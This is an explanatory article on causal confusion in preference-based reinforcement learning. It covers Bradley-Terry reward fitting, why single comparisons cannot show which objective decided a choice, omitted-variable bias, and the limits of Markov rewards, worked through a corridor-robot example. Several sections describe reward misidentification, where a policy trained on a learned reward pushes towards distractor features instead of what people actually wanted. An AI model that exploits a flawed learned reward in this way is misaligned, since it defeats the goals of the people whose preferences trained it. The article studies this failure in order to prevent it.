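# Causal confusion in preference-based reinforcement learning when one preference mixes several objectives

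## What does a reward learner know after a person picks one of two trajectories?

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains robots, game-playing programs and other software agents from comparisons. A person looks at two examples of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one. A program fits a numerical reward to many such choices, and a training algorithm then adjusts the agent to collect as much of that reward as it can. The method suits tasks for which nobody can write a good reward by hand. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. Most people can recognise a clean table, but few could define one in terms of a robot's sensor readings.

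People usually care about several things at once. In an example from *Preference-based Multi-Objective* (2025), a car passenger wants a safe, fast and comfortable ride. But the passenger answers the question "which ride was better?" with a single choice. That choice doesn't include the reason, so the fitted reward may favour the wrong aspect of the better ride, or something that merely coincided with it, and the agent will then pursue whatever the reward favours. Researchers call this error causal confusion.

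Two groups independently introduced reinforcement learning from preferences in 2011, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). Christiano and colleagues later scaled it up to deep neural networks, on Atari games and simulated robots. Developers who apply the approach to language models call it reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Kaufmann and colleagues treat RLHF as the broader term because it also covers corrections, advice and comments in plain language, though they concede that usage of the terms overlaps.

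### The pipeline

The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The process also has a distribution over starting states, a reward function that assigns a number to each state-action pair, and a discount factor that can make later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Following a policy produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions, and a short piece of a trajectory is a segment. A trajectory's return is the sum of its discounted rewards.

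Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return. Preference-based reinforcement learning has the same aim, but it uses comparisons between trajectories in place of a given reward function.

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) divides training into four repeating phases. In the first, the current policy acts in the environment and the program stores the resulting segments. This policy starts out random, so the early segments mostly show aimless movement.

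Next the program picks pairs of segments and asks a person to compare them. It can ask about only a small fraction of the possible pairs, because a thousand segments make 499,500 pairs. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), which trains a simulated robot arm, therefore uses a fixed number of comparisons per round. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long. Contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer, and a whole task took between half an hour and five hours of human time. A contractor could choose a clip, call the two equal, or declare them impossible to compare. Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and excluded pairs that the contractor could not compare.

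The third phase fits a reward model, usually a neural network, to the answers so far. The fourth improves the policy with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using the reward model's output in place of the missing reward. The improved policy then produces new trajectories, and the cycle starts again.

The program fits the reward model to comparisons between trajectories but then uses it to train a policy. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that this mismatch can lead to poor policies. The trained policy may produce trajectories quite unlike those that anyone compared, and the reward model will still assign them a reward.

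In many experiments, researchers generate the preferences with a known reward function, the true reward, instead of asking people. They hide this function from the learner and use it at the end to score the final policy. It is a poor guide to how people behave, but it lets researchers measure how far a learned reward differs from the true one, which is hard to do when the only standard is a person's own judgment.

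### From an answer to a reward

Fitting a reward to choices requires some assumption about how rewards produce choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write R(A) for the total reward of trajectory A. The probability that a person prefers A to B is then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))).

The modeled probability that a person picks one trajectory over another is a logistic function of the difference in their total rewards. Equal totals give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts from an equivalent form, in which each item has a positive strength and its chance of winning is its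 strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Setting each strength to the exponential of the reward gives the logistic function. The standard reward models for language models come from the same equation, with two pieces of text in place of two trajectories.

The fit itself works by penalising surprise. For each comparison the program computes the probability that the current reward model gives to the answer the person actually gave, and takes the negative logarithm:

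loss = −log P(chosen trajectory preferred to the other).

If the reward model scores the two trajectories equally, the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If the model gives the chosen trajectory a probability of 0.95, the loss falls to about 0.05, and if it gives that probability to the rejected one, the loss rises to about 3. Training adjusts the network to reduce the sum of these losses over all comparisons. This sum is the cross-entropy loss, and minimising it finds the reward under which the recorded choices were most likely.

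The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two trajectories' total rewards. Adding the same constant to both totals doesn't change the prediction, so comparisons cannot determine the reward's zero point. Christiano and colleagues normalised the learned reward to have a mean of zero.

The model makes strong assumptions about people. It assumes that a single number captures how good a trajectory is, as Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*. In its usual form, it also assumes that this number is the sum of the rewards collected within the segment. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, consider the second assumption flawed. They compare a car that is speeding towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it with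 one that escapes a crash with a scrape. The first car has collected more reward so far, because the scrape is penalized and the coming crash falls outside the clip. Most people would presumably still prefer the second. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a segment by how far it departs from the best available decisions, and their alternative model predicted real human choices better. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that summed reward nonetheless remains the most common assumption, partly because it is simpler to work with.

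People also press the wrong button by mistake at some constant rate, whereas the formula assumes that the chance of a wrong answer shrinks towards zero as the gap in reward between the trajectories grows. Christiano and colleagues allowed for these mistakes by assuming a 10 percent chance that any given answer was random.

### A robot in a corridor

It helps to have one small example in which all of these assumptions hold. A robot has to cross a corridor where people are walking. The person who judges it has two objectives. One is progress, p, and the other is clearance from people, c. The person values clearance twice as much as progress, so the overall value of a trajectory is

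u = p + 2c.

In trajectory X, the robot goes straight down the corridor and brushes past everyone, with p = 4 and c = 0, so u = 4. In trajectory Y, it keeps well away from people but doesn't get as far, with p = 1 and c = 3, so u = 7. The difference in u is 3, so the Bradley-Terry model gives Y a probability of 1/(1 + e^−3), or about 0.95, of being chosen. The person picks Y.

Under the formula for u, trajectory Y loses 3 points on progress and gains 6 on clearance compared with X, so clearance decided the choice. The learner has only the states and actions in X and Y and the label "Y". It does not have the formula, the weights of 1 and 2, the totals of 4 and 7, or the 0.95 probability of choosing Y. To estimate that probability, it would have to ask the person to compare the same pair many times, and roughly one answer in twenty would be X. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) state in *Causally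 Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* that a single comparison conveys at most one bit.

The corridor example simplifies the learner's problem by assuming that the person always answers and combines the objectives using fixed weights. Drago and colleagues study a harder problem, in which people may decline to choose when speed and safety conflict. Causal confusion can arise even under the simpler assumptions.

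### Where the term comes from

The phrase "causal confusion" comes from research on imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) is the central source, and its main example is a program that learns to drive from a camera inside the car. The picture shows the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking extremely well, so the program can reach a low error by braking when the light is on. On the road, the light comes on only after the program brakes, so a program that waits for the light never brakes. A second program, which sees the same picture with the dashboard covered, responds to pedestrians instead and drives well.

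De Haan and colleagues divide what the learner observes into causes, which influence the expert's action, and nuisance variables, which do not. The two are correlated in the recordings because both depend on what happened a moment earlier. The correlation holds as long as the expert drives, so testing on fresh recordings will not reveal that a learner mistakenly relies on nuisance variables. The mistake appears when the learner takes over, because its actions then determine what it observes next. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was fitted on and the data it later receives.

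De Haan and colleagues took standard control tasks and added the expert's previous action to what the learner observed. With this extra information, the learners needed many more demonstrations to reach the same performance, or never reached it. In the Atari game Pong, the learner with the extra information predicted unseen expert moves better than the learner without it, but played worse. De Haan and colleagues also cite earlier driving results from the video game GTA V. A program that received the car's recent path predicted the expert better than one that did not, but covered only about half the distance (145 against 269 in that study's units). It also collided about twice as often, though the collision counts varied widely.

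De Haan and colleagues define "causal misidentification" in their text, using it for policies that fail because they mistake the causes of the expert's actions. Later researchers have mostly kept "causal confusion", the phrase from the paper's title. It is still used in robotics, for example in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025), where six irrelevant cubes sit in fixed positions during training and their number varies afterwards.

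### From copied actions to learned rewards

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) extends the idea of causal confusion from imitation learning to preferences. The learner has to explain a person's choice between trajectories rather than an expert's action. The person's preference depends on the causal features of a trajectory and not on its distractor features, although the two may be correlated in the data. Causal confusion here means that the reward model relies on such correlations instead of what actually determined the choices.

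Tien and colleagues add a second term, reward misidentification, for a learned reward that predicts held-out preferences well but leads to poor behaviour under the true reward when a policy optimises it. The definition excludes reward models that predict held-out preferences badly, because they have failed to learn and the usual test will show it.

Causal confusion concerns what the reward model relies on, while the closely related term reward misidentification concerns how well the resulting policy performs. A reward model can rely on a distractor without doing harm, as long as the distractor occurs with the causal feature wherever the policy goes. But training tends to break that correlation, because it pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly. If the easiest way to get a high score is to produce the distractor without the causal feature, training is likely to find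 it.

### Two kinds of misplaced credit

Giving credit to a distractor is the more familiar error. Hwang and colleagues illustrate it with a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough for toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the person always prefers the large one. A reward model that uses only colour fits these answers perfectly, but given a large blue box and a small red one, it may well score the small red one higher. The same mistake could occur in the corridor if the robot happened to keep its distance mostly in the mornings, when sunlight lay on the floor. A reward model could then score the sunlight, which the person does not care about.

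The other error, which can occur without sunlight, is to attribute the effect of one real objective to another. Suppose the reward model for the corridor is the simplest possible one, a weighted sum of progress p and clearance c, with both weights starting at zero. The person chose trajectory Y, which is 3 lower on progress and 3 higher on clearance. The first gradient descent step therefore raises the weight on clearance and lowers the weight on progress by equal amounts. The model now penalises progress, even though the person values it, because the robot happened to be slower in the preferred trajectory. Further comparisons can correct this if they include pairs in which progress determined the choice.

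In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) modeled the reward for a self-driving car as a weighted sum of seven features, including speed, distance to other cars and position in the lane. A passenger could reasonably care about any of these, and the choice between two trajectories doesn't show which feature mattered most. After each comparison, the researchers therefore also asked which feature was most responsible for the choice.

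An engineer who knows that sunlight is irrelevant can fix the first error by removing sunlight from the reward model's input. Removing progress would not fix the second error, because a robot that is supposed to cross a corridor should be rewarded for progress, and only the weight on progress is wrong.

Many published experiments nevertheless test the first error. They use distractors that a researcher can add or remove, such as the added previous action, the cubes and the coloured boxes. Tien and colleagues also vary distractors, but in one of their tasks, where a robot feeds a patient, the main misleading correlation involved a causal feature. When a person weighs several objectives in a single answer, the learner can make both errors, and the second can occur even when the person cares about every feature in the data.

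## Why can one preference not show which objective decided it?

In the corridor, the learner has to find two unknown weights, and a comparison between two trajectories tests only one combination of them. Write f for the list of a trajectory's scores, here f = (p, c), and w for the list of weights. The total reward is the weighted sum

w·f = w_p p + w_c c.

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two totals. For trajectories A and B this is

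w·f(A) − w·f(B) = w·(f(A) − f(B)),

so the prediction depends on how the scores of A and B differ, and anything the two trajectories share drops out.

Trajectory Y scores 3 lower than X on progress and 3 higher on clearance. Even if the learner had the exact probability that the person picks Y, about 0.95, it could infer only that Y's reward is 3 higher than X's, so −3w_p + 3w_c = 3. The person's true weights, (1, 2), satisfy this equation, but so do (0, 1), which would mean that only clearance matters, and (−1, 0), which would mean that the person ignores clearance and dislikes progress. One equation cannot determine both weights, so the learner cannot tell which objective decided the choice.

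Further comparisons help only if they test a different combination. Suppose some list of numbers v satisfies v·(f(A) − f(B)) = 0 for every pair the person compared. Adding any multiple of v to the weights then leaves the predicted choice for each of those pairs unchanged, so the comparisons cannot rule out the new weights.

### Objectives that rise and fall together

Early in training, a robot may steer so erratically that progress and clearance go together. When it happens to steer well, it gets further and also misses more people. Suppose that in every pair the two scores differ by the same amount, t. The difference in reward is then

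w_p t + w_c t = (w_p + w_c) t,

and only the sum of the weights affects it. The weights (1, 2), (3, 0) and (0, 3) all add up to 3. They predict the same probability for every comparison and fit the data equally well, however many comparisons the person makes. Fresh comparisons from the same robot won't separate them either. Here v is (1, −1), because raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount changes nothing.

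The weights disagree about X and Y, where the robot trades one objective for the other:

| Weights (progress, clearance) | Reward of X | Reward of Y | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2), the person's own | 4 | 7 | Y |
| (3, 0) | 12 | 3 | X |
| (0, 3) | 0 | 9 | Y |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 6 | 6 | either |

With weights (3, 0), the model gives X a probability above 99.9 percent, but that reward gives a policy no incentive to avoid people. The weights (0, 3) predict the preference in this pair correctly, but a robot trained on them earns no reward for crossing the corridor.

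The last row shows the weights that gradient descent would reach if both started at zero. Every comparison moves both weights by the same amount, so they stay equal and end at 1.5 each. If they started at (1, −1), they would end at (2.5, 0.5), and the model would prefer X by 10 to 4. The person's answers are the same in both cases, so the starting point, which has nothing to do with the person, determines how the model trades progress against clearance.

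Hwang and colleagues' box example has the same structure, with size and colour in place of clearance and progress. The algebra is the same whether the second feature is a distractor or something the person cares about. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) use causal inference theory to reach the same conclusion, that nobody can separate the effects of two factors that are perfectly correlated in the data. If the correlation is strong but imperfect, the effects can be separated, but doing so takes many more comparisons. For example, if the differences in progress and clearance have equal variance and a correlation of 0.98, the learner needs roughly a hundred times as many comparisons to estimate the gap between the two weights as it needs to estimate their sum with the same precision.

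### Two comparisons that settle the weights

A second comparison can be enough. Take two more trajectories, X′ and Y′, where Y′ scores 4 higher on progress and 1 lower on clearance. The true difference in reward is 4·1 − 1·2 = 2, so the person picks Y′ with a probability of about 0.88. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the logarithm of the odds equals the difference in reward, so the two choice probabilities give two equations:

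−3w_p + 3w_c = 3

4w_p − w_c = 2.

Their only solution is (1, 2). The person never named an objective and gave only overall judgments, yet the learner recovers both weights.

With k features, the learner needs the choice probabilities for k pairs whose score differences are linearly independent, meaning no difference is a weighted sum of the others. Drago and colleagues describe this as the usual condition for identifying a linear Bradley-Terry reward. Some guarantees assume this condition. For example, *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) derives its results after excluding any direction that leaves all pairwise differences unchanged.

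A learner can still tell objectives apart when each preference mixes several of them, unless the comparisons never vary the objectives separately or the learner's features leave one out.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) supports the first half of this claim with a theorem about linear rewards. The paper proves that, with enough comparisons, the learned reward comes close to the true one, as measured by the errors in reward differences between the compared pairs. Weights of (3, 0) have no error by that measure in the equal-difference data, so the theorem allows the failure in the table.

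Zhu and colleagues also show that this can lead to a poor policy. In their four-action problem, a policy that takes the action with the highest learned reward loses at least 0.1 in expected true reward, no matter how many comparisons the learner receives. They propose a remedy called pessimism, which rates each policy by the lowest value that any plausible set of weights would give it. With pessimism, the loss in the four-action problem shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons. Pessimism steers the policy away from options whose value depends on the missing weights, but it does not reveal those weights, and its guarantee is useful only if the data cover the behaviour of a good policy.

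The two-equation solution also assumes that the reward is linear. If the person cares about clearance only up to one metre, for example, weights worked out from two pairs can be badly wrong for a third. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar do not assume linearity, so they need a much stronger condition, that every combination of the relevant features has some chance of appearing in the data.

### What remains open after every possible comparison

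A reward can also be a table with a separate number for each transition, meaning a step from one state to the next by some action. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that if the data were infinite and the Bradley-Terry model exactly right, the probabilities of people's choices between trajectory pieces of every length would determine the reward of every transition that can occur. No confusion between objectives would remain, because the data would contain every trade-off, including X against Y.

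Another ambiguity remains if people compare only complete trajectories. Suppose each state has a height, and the reward includes a bonus for climbing and an equal penalty for descending. Without discounting, the bonuses and penalties along a trajectory add up to its final height minus its starting height. If all trajectories have the same starting height and the same final height, this sum is the same for all of them and doesn't affect any comparison. Adding these bonuses and penalties is called potential shaping, and Skalse and colleagues also allow for discounting. This ambiguity is harmless here because potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal. Skalse and colleagues conclude more generally that ambiguity matters only when rewards that fit the data equally well lead to different results in use.

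When the compared clips are equally long, the comparisons do not determine the constant added to the reward at each step, and a wrong constant can do harm. In a grid world example from Knox and colleagues, an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. A learned reward of +1 per step fits such comparisons equally well, but its best policy is to avoid the goal for as long as possible. The derivation above also covers this case, because the number of steps is a feature whose difference between clips of equal length is always zero. Skalse and colleagues allow comparisons between clips of different lengths, which do reveal the constant, so their results do not contradict this.

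Learning the weights on a robot's features also doesn't necessarily reveal a person's separate objectives. Suppose one of the features is speed near people, and the person dislikes it for reasons of both safety and comfort. A total weight of −3 could consist of −2 for safety and −1 for comfort, or the other way round. Only the total affects the person's choices. Drago and colleagues prove that comparisons identify only the sum of the objectives in their model, even though people can also declare two trajectories incomparable. With two objectives, the comparisons don't determine which is which or how strongly they conflict, and with three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit equally well. The sum is enough to train a robot for this person's own trade-off, but someone who later wants to give comfort more weight would need to know the separate objectives.

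### An objective the learner cannot observe

The condition of linearly independent differences applies to the features the learner has. Suppose the corridor robot's reward model receives clearance but not progress, and that the data consist of many comparisons like the one between X′ and Y′. The person usually picks Y′, which scores 4 higher on progress and 1 lower on clearance. The true difference in reward is 2. The learner has a single weight, w_c, and has to explain this difference with a change of −1 in clearance:

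−1 · w_c = 2, so w_c = −2.

The person's actual weight on clearance is +2. The learned weight has the right size but the wrong sign, so a robot trained on this reward would try to get close to people. The reward model would assign a probability of more than 99 percent to the person preferring X over Y.

More generally, suppose that each extra unit of clearance comes with k extra units of progress, where k may be negative. The learner then fits

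w_c = 2 + k,

because it credits clearance with the effect of the progress that accompanied it. With k = −4, this gives −2. The sign reverses whenever a unit of clearance costs more than 2 units of progress. If clearance costs less than that, the learner only underestimates its weight, and if the two tend to rise together, it overestimates it. Statisticians know this problem as omitted-variable bias.

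More comparisons of the same kind only make the learner more certain of the wrong weight. A coverage check does not reveal the problem either, because one feature needs only one nonzero difference, and the data provide it. The learner also predicts held-out comparisons perfectly as long as each unit of clearance gained means the same loss of progress. A change in that ratio would expose the error. The pair X and Y fits a weight of +1, whereas the pair X′ and Y′ fits −2. If the data contain both pairs equally often, the best-fitting single weight is about 0.44. The learner then gives Y′ a probability of 0.39 where the true figure is 0.88, so checking its predictions reveals the error.

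Kobalczyk and van der Schaar exclude this case by assuming latent sufficiency, which means that the features capture everything about an option that affects its reward. Tien and colleagues include it in one of their causal diagrams of preference learning, where the true reward depends on unobserved features of the state. The diagram doesn't imply that the sign will reverse, because that depends on how the hidden feature varies with the visible ones. The damage in practice therefore has to be measured in the robot experiments with hidden features.

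### From probabilities to single answers

So far the learner has had exact choice probabilities, but in practice it usually gets one answer per pair. Even repeated answers give a poor estimate of the probability. A person who picks Y with probability 0.95 has a 36 percent chance of picking it twenty times in a row, and an observed frequency of 100 percent corresponds to an infinite difference in reward.

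If the person makes no mistakes, a single answer gives only an inequality. Choosing Y over X implies that w_c is at least as large as w_p. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) explains that each answer cuts the space of possible weights along a plane through the origin and keeps one side, called a half-space. Several answers leave a cone. If the person also picks Y′ over X′, then w_c is at most 4w_p. The two answers show that the weight on progress is positive and that clearance counts for between one and four times as much. The true ratio is 2. Weights ten times as large would satisfy the same inequalities, so error-free answers can reveal only the ratio between the weights, not their size.

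Such cuts can narrow the cone quickly. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) proves that random half-space constraints reduce the ambiguity about the reward exponentially. This result depends on the constraints being random. If the two options in every pair differ by the same amount in progress and clearance, every error-free answer yields the same inequality, w_p + w_c ≥ 0. The first answer removes half of the possible directions for the weights, and later answers remove no more. A designer who can choose the pairs might therefore look for ones that cut in a new direction.

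Rare situations cause a milder form of the problem. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) includes a simulation in which each comparison tests exactly one feature, so the data cover all directions only after every feature has appeared. The simulation runs 10,000 trials for each setting and counts how often this happens. If a feature appears in 1 percent of comparisons, the learner needs about 300 comparisons for a 95 percent chance of encountering it at least once. A single answer about that feature would still give little more than the sign of its weight.

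The person mistakenly picks X′ over Y′ about 12 percent of the time. A learner that treated this answer as a strict inequality would infer that clearance has at least four times the weight of progress, which would permanently exclude the true weights. The Bradley-Terry loss avoids this because a mistaken answer increases the loss for the true weights but doesn't rule them out.

Mistakes in a person's comparisons are also useful, because the error rate depends on the size of the difference in reward. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that pays 11 or −10 with equal probability. The gamble is worth taking, since its average is 0.5. If the prize is 9 instead, the average is −0.5 and the safe action is better. But a person who never makes mistakes ranks the three outcomes in the same order in both cases: prize, safety, loss. Even infinitely many such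 comparisons between outcomes would not show whether to gamble, but noisy ones can. Skalse and colleagues make the general point that noiseless comparisons reveal only the order of the trajectories, while Bradley-Terry noise also reveals how far apart they are in reward.

They add that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, as the gamble shows. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person would wrongly choose safety over a prize of 11 about once in 60,000 answers, and over a prize of 9 about once in 8,000. Nobody collects enough comparisons of one pair to tell these rates apart. If people also press the wrong button a few times in a hundred, those slips will hide the difference. The size of the weights also depends on assumptions about noise. Zhu and colleagues fix the amount of noise in advance; if it is unknown, the size of the weights can't be determined, because doubling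 them has the same effect on choices as halving the noise.

### When the reward model is a neural network

A neural network can compute almost any function of the states and actions, so it can fit the same preferences in far more ways than a model that only weights two named scores. For any finite set of comparisons, a sufficiently flexible network could change its reward for a state that appears in none of the clips without changing any of its predictions about the data. The function it learns depends on its architecture, starting weights and training procedure, as well as on the preferences.

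The classical theory of the Bradley-Terry model is of limited help because it assumes a fixed set of items, each with its own score. *ResponseRank* (2025) summarises the standard result that comparisons determine these scores, up to a shared constant, if the items are strongly connected, meaning that a chain of wins leads from any item to any other. A learner that compares mostly new trajectories has no such fixed set, so it must score each trajectory from what it learned about similar ones. *ResponseRank* concludes that the learner's comparisons are meaningful only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect.

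Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, extend the idea of connection to neural networks. They first prove that, if a Bradley-Terry reward exists, perfect fitting recovers the correct choice probabilities for the kinds of pairs in the data, but the guarantee does not extend to other pairs. They also define a number, connectivity, that is low if two reward functions can nearly agree on the compared pairs but differ widely on the items of interest. For a linear reward, connectivity measures how well the data cover the least-covered direction. It would be zero for the equal-difference corridor data.

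In Pukdee and colleagues' experiments with small synthetic networks, low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. This makes sense because connectivity describes the worst case, and the true reward may not depend on the poorly covered direction. They also trained linear reward models on four public sets of preferences between texts and tested each model on one of the sets, UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback did best, at 82.2 percent. Of the other three sets, the one with by far the highest connectivity led to an accuracy of 78.4 percent, against 74.0 and 74.8 percent for the remaining two. But of those two, the set with higher connectivity led to the lower accuracy, and four data sets are too few to establish a trend.

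*Helping or Herding?* (2023) gives more direct evidence that preferences do not fully determine the reward a neural network learns. It compares 25 reward models for text, which were about equally accurate on data like their training data but diverged on other data. Models that started from different pretraining runs agreed substantially less than models that shared one. The starting weights had the same effect in the corridor example, where they determined which reward was learned when several fit the comparisons equally well. The experiment with the 25 models does not show which features they relied on, so it cannot establish whether any of them had mistaken one objective for another.

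## Can a single reward function represent such a preference at all?

When progress and clearance always rose together, several rewards fitted the person's answers equally well, and a comparison like X against Y would have distinguished between them. But if none of the rewards the program can fit would reproduce the answers, more comparisons don't help. Statisticians call a model with this problem misspecified.

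### A preference that no sum of rewards can match

Reduce the corridor to a robot with one state and two actions. Action a adds 1 to progress and action b adds 1 to clearance. The person now wants a balance, and values a trajectory at the smaller of its two totals, min(p, c). The reward model assigns some reward r(a) to each use of a and r(b) to each use of b. Three of the possible four-step trajectories are enough to cause trouble:

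| Trajectory | Progress | Clearance | Value to the person | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aaaa | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4r(a) |
| bbbb | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4r(b) |
| aabb | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2r(a) + 2r(b) |

The person prefers aabb to both aaaa and bbbb. The learned reward of aabb is the average of the learned rewards of aaaa and bbbb. An average can't be larger than both of the numbers it comes from, so no choice of r(a) and r(b) ranks aabb above both.

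Fitting the model anyway can produce a policy that does worse than random choice. If the person's answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, they pick aabb over aaaa or bbbb 88 percent of the time. If the two comparisons appear equally often in the data, the best fit is r(a) = r(b), which predicts 50 percent for every pair. If three quarters of the comparisons are against aaaa and the rest against bbbb, the best fit gives b about 0.4 more reward per step than a. A policy trained on that reward produces bbbb, which is worth nothing to the person, while choosing between a and b at random would be worth 1.25 on average.

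### Ways around the proof

The proof assumes that the reward at each step depends only on the current state and action, that the state never changes, and that a trajectory's reward is the sum over its steps. The proof also works with discounting, which gives earlier steps more weight, because the reward for aabb is still a weighted average of the rewards for aaaa and bbbb.

Adding a clock to the state helps only a little. The reward can then favour a in the first two steps and b in the last two, which ranks aabb highest. But bbaa is also worth 2 to the person. Together, aabb and bbaa contain each action once at every step, as do aaaa and bbbb, so the two pairs have the same total reward. The balanced trajectories therefore can't both outrank the unbalanced ones.

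Adding history to the state solves the problem. If the state includes the running totals of progress and clearance, the reward for each step can be the amount by which that step raises the smaller total. Trajectory aabb then earns 0, 0, 1 and 1, which adds up to 2. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) give the general version in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, where the reward for each step is the change it makes to the value of the history so far. This works for any preference that satisfies the standard axioms of expected utility theory, one of which requires the person to prefer one option in every pair or be indifferent between them. In general, it requires remembering the whole history. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, doubt that a program could reasonably learn such rewards, because the number of possible histories grows so fast with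 their length. Two running totals are enough in this example, but the designer has to know to include them.

A reward model can also score a whole trajectory instead of adding up scores for each step, the way reward models for language usually score a whole reply. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only a total for each trajectory, so such a model can assign 0, 0 and 2 directly. The agent then gets its reward only at the end and has to learn which steps led to it. It also needs its own memory or clock, because a policy that sees the same state at every step can do no better than the random policy, which scores 1.25.

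Bowling and colleagues also identify the extra condition under which a reward without memory is enough. Putting the same step in front of two histories may shrink the difference in their values, but only by a factor that depends on that step. The preference for balance violates this condition. The one-step histories a and b are both worth 0. Putting a in front turns them into aa, worth 0, and ab, worth 1, and no factor can turn a difference of 0 into a difference of 1.

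### Which tasks a reward without memory can express

A Markov reward depends only on the current step. Abel and colleagues considered three ways to specify a task: as a set of acceptable policies, as a ranking of policies, or as a ranking of trajectories, which comes closest to what people provide in preference-based reinforcement learning. For each, they proved that some tasks have no matching Markov reward. One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that use each action in exactly one state. If a reward makes both of these policies optimal, then both actions are optimal in both states, so the two unacceptable policies are also optimal.

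Tasks that no reward function can represent are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most of them with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward, and the proportion with one fell as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. They also give an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists, but it needs a complete description of the environment and the task.

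Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider rules that rank policies by their expected returns on several separate rewards. They prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce such a ranking only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. Apart from degenerate cases, a single reward therefore cannot represent maximising the worst-scoring objective or giving one objective strict priority over another. It also cannot represent a rule that many people would want in the corridor, which is to keep a minimum average clearance and then go as fast as possible.

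Their theorem concerns average scores, whereas a person in preference-based learning judges individual trajectories. For example, the policy that picks a or b at random averages 2 on progress and 2 on clearance, so the smaller of its two averages is 2, but the person values its trajectories at only 1.25 on average. The four-step proof is therefore not a special case of the theorem, although both concern the smaller of two scores.

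The theorem also requires the reward to rank every policy correctly. If the reward only has to make one chosen policy optimal, a Markov reward exists for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. Skalse and Abate defend the stricter requirement by arguing that training rarely finds the best policy in a complex task, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that training finds. They leave open how much performance a program loses by using a single reward anyway.

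Another of their theorems covers diminishing returns. Suppose a person values each additional unit of total clearance less than the one before. A Markov reward for clearance still ranks trajectories correctly on that objective, but no Markov reward also captures how much better one trajectory is than another. The Bradley-Terry model computes choice probabilities from the sizes of these differences. The proof assumes that the discount factor is at least 0.5 and that every sequence of states and actions is possible. In an environment with fewer possible sequences, a suitable reward may exist.

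### Is one number enough?

Researchers disagree about how much these limits matter. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesise in *Reward is enough* that an agent which maximises a single reward in a rich environment will develop the abilities associated with intelligence. They note that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Their best argument is that pursuing a single goal in a complex environment forces an agent to balance many other goals. AlphaZero received +1 for winning a game of Go and −1 for losing, and it learned to balance influence against territory and attack against defence without anyone setting weights for them. They also define the environment so that the reward it produces can depend on the whole history, which allows a reward based on running totals.

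In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply that weighted sums cannot select some good compromises. Suppose a robot can follow three policies, which score (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1.5, 1.5) on progress and clearance. All three lie on the Pareto front, meaning that switching from any of them to another improves one objective only by worsening the other. With non-negative weights, the compromise scores 1.5(w_p + w_c), while the better of the two extremes scores at least 2(w_p + w_c). No such weights select the compromise, although a person who cares most about the lower of a policy's two scores would choose it.

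Vamplew and colleagues add that no single number can represent strict priority of one objective over another. This is true when scores vary continuously, but with finitely many possible outcomes, a large enough weight on the first objective has the same effect. They also argue, more practically, that an agent that learns from separate rewards can adjust quickly when someone changes the weights, and that people can inspect the trade-off it made. An agent that has only received the total lacks the information for either. They concede that an agent with a single reward might develop internal rewards, as evolution gave animals hunger and thirst, but they think designing the separate rewards directly is easier. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) offers some support by proving that several Markov rewards together can characterise any set of deterministic policies.

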